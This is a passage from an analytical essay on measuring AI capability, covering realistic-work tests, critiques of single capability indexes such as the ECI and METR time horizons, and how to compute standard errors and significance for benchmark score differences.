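In a larger test that Epoch AI published in November, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level when analyzing a data center.

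None of the six models produced work that Epoch AI would have accepted from an employee, so a pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished them. The graders also marked by hand how close each model came to that standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's own index, the ECI. That index combines tests that evaluators can score cheaply, so it could easily miss a difference in judgment or care. But Hong's result covers only one research organization's work, judged by its own standard, and a bank or a design studio might find a different gap, or none.

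### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI has a much larger supply of real tasks, because its researchers hand work to coding agents all day. According to its September report, a separate AI agent reads the records and classifies each task as a success or failure, and OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

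In the months before that report, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only unaided successes would have cut that group's success rate by more than half. The first two rows below show the rates from OpenAI's November update for tasks that agents completed on their own. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two time ranges.

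| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed because the agents improved relatively more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are also much less certain because they depend on extending the curve well below two hours.

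Success rates also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

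With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the models. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring fell to a fifth of the tasks, the rate would drop to about 36% with the same models. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed what they delegate as the agents got better, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The models improved more than the table suggests if employees began handing over harder tasks, and less if they learned which tasks to keep away from the agents.

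### Naam's comparison

Naam relies on data like these to argue against METR's chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

Naam gets the benchmark figures by converting ECI scores into 80% horizons, using the rule that the horizon doubles every five points. This takes the estimate beyond the models METR measured, but the conversion doesn't create the gap. Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the METR chart he reproduces, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is still 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

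He also adjusts OpenAI's figure upward, because researchers may give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. METR tries to remove such problems from its suite. The correction can be large at a high success rate. If nobody could have completed 10% of the tasks behind the October curve in the table, an 80% success rate on the solvable tasks would be a 72% rate overall, and the 80% horizon would double from 16 to 32 minutes. The 50% horizon would rise by only about a third. Naam says that his main conclusions hold despite the uncertainty in his adjustments, and a factor of two would indeed leave a wide gap.

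The two sources also define human time differently. METR's times are for someone new to the project, but an OpenAI researcher usually knows the code and the experiment already. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such a person, a task that counts as 30 minutes at OpenAI might count as several hours in METR's suite. Naam accepts that experts in a field can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but replies that his gaps are larger than that. Dividing by ten reduces the gaps to factors of 3.3 and 4.1.

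Differences in the work itself could easily explain the remaining gap. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and OpenAI's own rates differ by a factor of three between monitoring and serving code. The two quantities are therefore not directly comparable, and a ratio of 33 doesn't measure METR's error on its own tasks.

Naam is right about how people use the chart, though. Someone who gives an agent a day of research because its horizon is nine hours will usually be disappointed. OpenAI's figures are the better guide for that decision, despite their faults. Naam also argues that progress at OpenAI is far slower than forecast, but that conclusion depends heavily on the threshold. He relies on the 80% horizon between June and October, whereas at 50% the rates in the table show fairly rapid growth.

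### Work that calls for judgment

According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations in one of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The second task probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments that people have rated. METR (2026) included it among five tasks in its pre-release testing of Claude Opus 5.5. Another of the five was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

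Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports two findings about AI-designed evaluations that seem to conflict. METR's employees didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design only has to be competent to meet the bar, and usefulness is a higher standard. The result would then resemble Epoch AI's, with clear improvement between releases but no finished work that anyone would use.

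Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### The expenditure horizon

A quality score leaves out what the work cost. METR has proposed a measure that includes cost, the expenditure horizon (explained in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). It is the budget at which people and an AI agent, each given that amount to improve the same thing, achieve the same improvement. With a small budget, the agent may achieve more because it finds the easy improvements quickly. As budgets grow, it stops finding new ones, and people overtake it.

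METR estimated how much human work goes into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest on which it later based a task for Opus 5.5. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR asked two of the most active contributors how long their improvements took and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort independently. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Much of the human time went into ideas that failed, and METR considers the figure very uncertain.

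Six models then worked alone from an already highly optimized version of the program, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would buy a speedup of about 4%.

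The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. One low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 impressed him, but he regarded most of the other ideas as just adjusting settings.

The measure puts AI fees, experiment costs and wages into one unit, and it counts partial progress. But it depends directly on the price of human work. If a model's gains level off at 1.2%, its horizon is 1.2 × $2,500, or $3,000. If people need only half as long as METR estimates, the same model has a horizon of $1,500. A new model that achieves the same speedup with less compute has the same horizon, as long as both models level off before people catch up. The starting point also matters, because most of the easy improvements were gone before the models began.

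The study also leaves out people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

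This comparison is unusually close to what a buyer wants to know about a new release. Everyone had the same task, people were randomly assigned a model, and the result is measured in hours of their time. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and one optimization task may not resemble a researcher's other work.

### The price of realism

Realistic tests are slow and expensive to run, and their results are less precise because they have few tasks. GDPx has 206 tasks, and if each counts equally, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is about six tasks. METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. A small test can still establish a large difference, like the twenty-point gap between Fable 5.2 and its rivals on the Remote Labor Index, but it can't establish which of two successive releases is better when their scores are close.

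Expert grading is also slow, while new models appear every few weeks. Grading with a model, as OpenAI does for its internal tasks, would be faster, but in Hong's study the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI grader may be safe for checking whether a training run finished, because the records contain the answer, but much less so for judging a research proposal.

Human graders also disagree with each other. Some of that disagreement comes from flaws in the test, and more graders and clearer instructions can reduce it. The rest comes from real differences in what people will accept. If half of all clients would accept a design and half would reject it, an evaluator who forced the graders to agree would hide that split from buyers, who need to know about it.

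Realistic tasks often contain confidential material, so outsiders usually have to trust the organization that owns the tasks. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on its internal progress, and praises OpenAI for publishing more. One advantage of secrecy is that developers elsewhere can't train their models on the tasks.

Standards can also drift. A company's staff may expect more from AI once they are used to it, and the tasks they delegate will change. GDPval avoids most of this by comparing every model with the same kind of professional work, and METR's pilot kept the task fixed. But a fixed test can saturate, as GDPval did within months. Epoch AI's February article accepts less rigor for more realism, and recommends picking a set of actual work tasks and regularly checking how much AI has improved at them.

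Tests on real work can disagree as much as benchmarks do. Epoch AI's graders put Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra scores higher on GDPx. OpenAI reports that Astra also leads by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. The two scores on that test aren't quite comparable, because Astra's covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. The organizers excluded the other nine because a fallback model was used on them. A company with thousands of routine assignments might choose Astra on cost alone, while one that needs a few careful research reports might reasonably pay for Fable. Epoch AI's writer wants people in many occupations to repeat his experiment with their own tasks, because his results are weak evidence about other jobs.

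## The case against any single scale

Critics of single scales think more testing might never settle whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is better overall, for two separate reasons. The first is that capability has several dimensions, so a single number hides what a model is worse at. The second is that even if one dimension were enough to rank every model, the distances along it might not mean anything, in which case nobody could work out how much better one model is than another.

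A scale may lack equal units, or the things it ranks may differ in more than one dimension. Either problem can occur without the other. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. The order is valid, but a mineral at 10 isn't twice as hard as one at 5. Rectangles can be measured in exact units, but they have two dimensions. A 2-by-9 rectangle is longer and narrower than a 4-by-4 one, so which is bigger depends on what you need it for.

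### How much one factor explains

The ECI's formula assumes that a single ability determines every score. If so, the more capable of two models would have the higher expected score on every benchmark. The assumption is false if two models swap places between benchmarks by margins too large for chance or test conditions to explain. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 may be an example, since GPT-6 Astra scored higher on FrontierMath Tier 4 but lower on Humanity's Last Exam. But a few such reversals matter little if one ability still explains nearly all the other results.

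Researchers often analyze benchmark scores with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier components, until no variation is left.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests. Larger samples have given lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the related method of factor analysis and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found about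 66% across 591 models.

These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. If children aged five to fifteen take a spelling test and an arithmetic test, their scores will correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. The correlation would be much weaker within one school class. Krakauer's sample is like the mixed-age group, as it runs from Llama 2 to OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a random pair of models the same way about 77% of the time. The rate is probably lower for two models released in the same month.

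Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 on. The drop could mean that models have become more specialized since reasoning models arrived, but four models are far too few to establish this, and Krakauer presents the result as suggestive.

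### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after the first component. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive and fairly similar weight in it, so it looks like general capability.

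The second component was only borderline significant. It had high weights for tests of AI agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights for a video test (−0.35) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). A model that scored high on it was therefore good at working through tasks with tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

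The jokingly named "Claudiness" component bears on why a general factor exists at all. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each skill takes separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at math.

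The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a model for a task no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a higher index score is good evidence that the model will do better at that task too, but in the contingent world it might only show that the developer put more effort into the skills people test.

The general factor may also partly reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the usual factor analyses ignore size even though larger models do better on almost everything, so the dominant factor becomes a proxy for parameter count. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores, with some measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and no longer needed the dominant factor. It also predicted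 results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its performance. If Kearns is right, a general factor is good at separating large models from small ones but less useful for comparing two flagships of similar size.

### Four axes, with people on them

The clearest evidence against a single dimension comes from comparing models with people. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on the graduate science questions of GPQA. Many models do the reverse, and no single ability score can rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other.

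In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the ECI to four axes and included human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each model or group of people has four abilities, one per axis, and each benchmark weights those abilities differently, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

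| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had run the newest models on the tests that define it |

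The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version did. But the name of an axis can be misleading. Every model since 2023 scores above every human group on the science axis, including models that nobody would have trusted with research. The researchers think the science benchmarks mostly reward broad recall, which no human specialist can match.

The axes also depend on many assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further information the program produced different axes on each run. The researchers therefore required experts to score at least as high as generalists on every axis, and nudged the program towards rating each new model in a family above the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly by putting them much lower on the agentic axis. In those runs,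 the best models were about to overtake every human group on that axis but were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

### Same order, different distances

Suppose three successive releases score 10, 20 and 30 on some scale. Squaring the scores or taking their square roots keeps the releases in the same order.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10, then 10 |
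| Score squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | 300, then 500 |
| Square root of score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.3, then 1.0 |

Progress is steady in the first row, accelerating in the second and slowing in the third. If the scores only show which release is better, all three rows fit the evidence equally well. Anyone who says progress was steady must also explain why the original score has the right units.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can do this for AI because there is "no good y-axis" for capability. The leading charts disagree in the same way as the table. Progress looks like a fairly straight line on the ECI, while METR's time horizons curve upward. As a rule of thumb, 5 ECI points double the horizon, so when the ECI rises in equal steps from 150 to 155, 160 and 165, the horizon grows from one hour to two, four and eight. Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the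 same picture with a transformed axis.

The choice of scale affects how large one advance looks relative to another, even when the order of the models is not in dispute. Three accounts of the jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rank the models in the same order but differ on the relative size of the jumps. Many people were more impressed by the first jump. Ho and colleagues, in a fit that included early models, found a gain of about 0.6 units for the first and 1.0 for the second. Lewis notes that the second jump was about 30 times larger than the first when measured in hours of human work.

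### Lewis's argument, measure by measure

Lewis's general point is that inferring capability from a score depends on two links. The score must reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures must correspond to what people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking. If you get 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and I get 4, you are probably better at mathematics. But we could conclude that you are 50% better only if both links were almost exact. They are in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long to run 100 meters is about half as fast, but not in football, where a player's value doesn't rise in proportion to running speed or anything else a coach can time.

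Raw benchmark scores fail this test most obviously, since zero rarely means complete inability and 100% rarely means mastery. A one-point gain can also be worth more at some parts of the scale than at others. An autopilot that is right 95% of the time is useless, and almost all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For a model that proposes scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes would be worth far more than a later improvement in the success rate.

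Ratings based on wins do better because they have a real unit. In the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ratings, each competitor has a strength, and doubling that strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. But the odds of winning don't show how much better a model is. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, and few people would call it a thousand times better at coding. The gap also depends on the judge. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's rating lead is therefore much larger with the first employer, although neither worker has changed. Similarly, Arena's gaps could widen if its voters became more discerning.

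The ECI's units come from its S-shaped curve, and Lewis compares this with IQ, whose points come from fitting ranks to a bell curve. In their own robustness test, Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On the straight line, going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, but on the S-curve it takes three times as much. In cross-validation, the straight line had an R² of 0.868 and the S-curve 0.864, so the results give no reason to prefer either spacing of the units.

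Lewis concedes that this problem is fairly minor for the broad shape of the ECI chart, because the chart looks similar even when ranks replace the scores (the correlation is about 0.97). He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Ranks are an extreme example, because a developer with a much stronger model could raise the top rank by one by releasing it at once, or by a hundred by reaching it through a hundred small releases. The ECI is less crude, but it can separate changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

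The Rasch model, a stricter form of item response theory, avoids part of this problem by requiring every test to have the same slope, so one unit changes the odds of success by the same factor on every test. Lewis replies that even if someone assembled such a set of benchmarks, the unit would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and its relation to skill in mathematics or programming would still be unknown.

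Another candidate is a language model's error in predicting the next word fragment in a text, which is the task it learns from. Researchers can measure this error precisely. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which has exact units but correlates only weakly with intelligence, so reacting twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as clever.

Lewis points out that treating hours as units of capability leads to odd conclusions, even though time horizons seem the best candidate for a single scale because they have a true zero and a familiar unit. He uses estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The 426-minute difference is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so by this measure one version update would be a greater advance than the whole history of AI before it. It is more sensible to count doublings, which makes the update worth 1.3 doublings, compared with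 about 6.4 between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

Lewis suspects that the exponential growth comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. He might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly, but he wouldn't conclude that the student is hundreds of times more capable. If he is right, steady improvement in a model would appear as exponential growth in human hours. He admits that the numbers also fit the opposite explanation, in which time is the right measure and capability is growing exponentially.

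The argument is strong against claims about how much "capability" has grown, but much weaker against claims about a specific quantity. It is meaningful to say that one model's horizon on METR's tasks is twice as long as another's, however uncertain the estimates are. Lewis also accepts that people can often compare gaps without units. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Someone can likewise judge that one release was a bigger step than another without being able to defend the claim that it was twice as big.

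### What a pooled score can predict

People who pool benchmarks can reply that a scale doesn't need equal units to be useful, as long as it predicts things. Early thermometers were useful even though mercury and alcohol expand unevenly and give slightly different scales. A formula that describes each model with one number reached an R² of 0.86 in cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest. That is strong support for the formula, though some of the accuracy is easy to achieve because the formula also accounts for which benchmarks are hard for every model. The hidden scores also come from models and benchmarks with other results in the data, so cross-validation doesn't test the formula on a new kind of work.

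Forecasting METR's time horizons is a tougher test, since METR runs its own tasks. Aigazine reported that in December 2025 Epoch AI used ECI scores to forecast time horizons of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. The relationship behind these forecasts had an R² of 0.92. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Lee's figures imply about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, so both forecasts were too low by a factor of almost two. The miss is less serious than it looks because METR's original interval for Opus 4.5 included the forecast, although the narrower interval from its larger task suite just excludes it.

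R² can be high despite errors of this size because horizons vary so much. Suppose models' horizons are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 4 minutes to 12 hours. An R² of 0.85, the figure Ho and colleagues found, then leaves a typical error of a factor of about 1.8. That is small next to the 180-fold range but larger than the difference between most successive releases.

In spring 2026, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index with its own private benchmarks added, to predict time horizons. The fit to earlier models' 50% horizons had an R² above 0.99. The paper forecast an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR then measured 3 hours 6 minutes. According to the follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, METR had tested an early version of Mythos from February or March, while the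 AECI score belonged to the version launched in April. This is a plausible explanation for the error, because the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. But METR hadn't published a result for the launch version, so nobody could check the forecast properly.

The follow-up also shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of tests. After Anthropic recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, the forecast for the same Mythos model fell from 5.5 hours to 4.6. In February 2026, another forecaster using an extended ECI first placed Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Adding scores for a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks and put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead.

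A pooled score therefore gives a good rough estimate of what a model can do before anyone has run the slower tests, but it poorly predicts which of two neighboring releases will do better on one of those tests.

### Doing without a single number

The simplest alternative is a profile, with a separate score for each skill. Epoch AI partly does this with its indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) proposes finding the skills with factor analysis, which separates variation that tasks share from variation specific to each task. A profile can also give a separate time horizon for each kind of work.

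A profile is especially useful for specialized models, which Epoch AI acknowledges may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field. But each score in a profile is less precise because it rests on fewer tests, and the four-axis index shows how unstable the result can be when data are sparse. A gain of 5 is also no easier to interpret on a mathematics scale than on a general one.

A profile also doesn't settle which model to prefer. One cautious rule is to rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and to leave all other pairs unranked. Mathematicians call this a partial order. It doesn't require weights or equal units, because stretching a scale doesn't change which model scores higher on it.

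Ranking one model above another only when it scores higher on every test can leave most pairs unranked. Four models had top-ten ratings on both Arena's text and web development leaderboards in late November. Of the six pairs, the rule can order only one, Gemini 4 Carbon above Gemini 4 Neon, and Carbon's lead in web development was four points, well within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 stay unranked because one leads by five points on text and the other by two on web development. Each added test can leave more pairs unranked, and a single contaminated score can block a ranking that every other test supports. The rule is most useful for spotting models that nobody needs to consider because another model is better on every test.

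Someone choosing a model can instead weight the results for a specific use. Suppose a firm has coding tasks that would take people 300 hours each month and document work that would take them 100. Model X completes 60% of the coding and 40% of the document work, while model Y completes 50% and 80%. X therefore handles 180 + 40 = 220 hours of work and Y handles 150 + 80 = 230, so Y is the better choice. X would be better if the firm had more than four times as much coding as document work.

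This gives that firm a common unit, because an hour of completed work means the same thing in both rows. But the firm has to test models on its own tasks, and the answer may be wrong for another firm. The calculation also leaves out the time spent checking work and repairing failures.

Lewis favors economic measures for a similar reason. The amount people will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, in a unit everyone understands, though it doesn't show how much capability the upgrade adds. He calls such measures only the least bad, because value also depends on products, prices and habits. Lewis notes that as time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies first found that AI made software developers about 20% less productive, then found, with many caveats, that it made them about 20% more productive.

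## How large a difference must be before it counts

Even without combining benchmarks, a reader has to decide whether a two-point lead on one of them shows that a model is better. The lead could also come from luck or from a difference in how evaluators tested the two models. The ECI and METR's time horizons come with intervals that account for some of the luck, but most tables in model announcements give scores without intervals.

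Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that developers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain its lead. The paper adapted standard formulas from other sciences to AI benchmarks. Researchers have since tested those formulas on real results and found some cases where they fail.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose an older release answers 80% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly and a newer one answers 82%. With 500 other questions of the same kind, both scores would have been slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation.

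A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If a model's true success rate is *p*, its result on a question is 1 − *p* above average with probability *p*, and *p* below average with probability 1 − *p*. The variance (the average squared deviation) is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is its square root:

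standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the older release and 1.7 for the newer one. The variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much only 5% of the time. The two-point lead is only 0.8 standard errors, and it would have to be 4.9 points to be significant.

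### Comparing question by question

That calculation doesn't account for the fact that both releases answered the same questions. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both scores, and much of the luck cancels out when you subtract one from the other.

Suppose the newer release alone is right on 20 questions (4%), the older one alone is right on 10 (2%), and they get the same result on the other 470. If these outcomes are scored 1, −1 and 0 respectively, the average score is 0.02 and the average square is 0.06, so the variance is 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596. The standard error is √(0.0596/500), or about 1.1 points. The 2-point lead is now 1.83 standard errors, just below the threshold, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.1 points.

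Only the 30 questions on which the releases differ affect the result. If the releases were equally good, each of these questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10% of the time. A split of 21 to 9 would have been significant.

A difference below the threshold doesn't show that the releases are equal. If the newer one really is two points better, a test with this standard error would detect the improvement only about 45% of the time. Researchers call this probability the test's power and usually aim for 80%, which here would require a true lead of about 3.1 points.

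Miller used the same reasoning to recommend at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. The assumptions in the worked example give a variance of 1/12 for the difference between the models, but the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9. Correcting this lowers the figure to about 730 questions. However, the example also assumes that models never vary their answers, so 730 is too low for most tests.

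*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares over 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar strength is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Two typical models scoring around 80% would therefore disagree on about 16% of the questions, a more realistic figure than the 6% in the example. Detecting a three-point difference between them would take about 1,400 questions.

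| Comparison on 500 questions, scores near 80% | Standard error of the gap | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores only | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Same questions, typical pair of models | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Same questions, models disagree on 6% | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |

Wang's rule is useful because developers rarely publish results question by question. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about three points on GDPx. If each task counts as pass or fail, that lead has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead on the Remote Labor Index is about five standard errors, even without pairing.

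### Running the test again

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from variation in the model's answers. Running every question *K* times divides the second part by *K* but doesn't change the first. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two runs reduce the total variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs reduce it by half, but even unlimited runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

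Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variation that comes from the questions. Miller recommended both techniques but had no data on how much repetition helps. Wang found that most of the remaining variation usually comes from models' answers changing between runs. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that solve about half must be 11 points apart for the difference to count if you compare their separate scores. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

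Run-to-run variation is also large when models work as agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers), making 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran the test once could therefore report a two- or three-point improvement that was entirely luck. The three models tested were open models that solved between about 16% and 64% of the problems, and scores have less room to vary when a model solves nearly all of them.

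Turning the temperature down to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still change the output slightly. The runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew into different solutions. Lowering the temperature also changed what the researchers were measuring. The DeepSWE-preview model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the harnesses. For this reason, Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

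In the same data, the score varies widely with how repeated attempts are counted. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Readers can't compare a developer's score with another unless they know which of these measures each one uses.

Wang objects that the published error bars for Terminal-Bench include only the variation between runs. They are enough for someone who cares only about those particular tasks. But most people want to know how good a model is at command-line work in general, and for them the choice of tasks is another source of error. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, so a single run that scores 50% has a total standard error of about 5 points.

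### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that each question provides separate evidence. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one text. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions can provide little more evidence than one.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. These terms are large when scores within a group tend to be similar. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

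In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect by drawing many small tests from a larger collection of GSM-Symbolic questions. GSM-Symbolic produces variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. A small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the 100 questions came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten.

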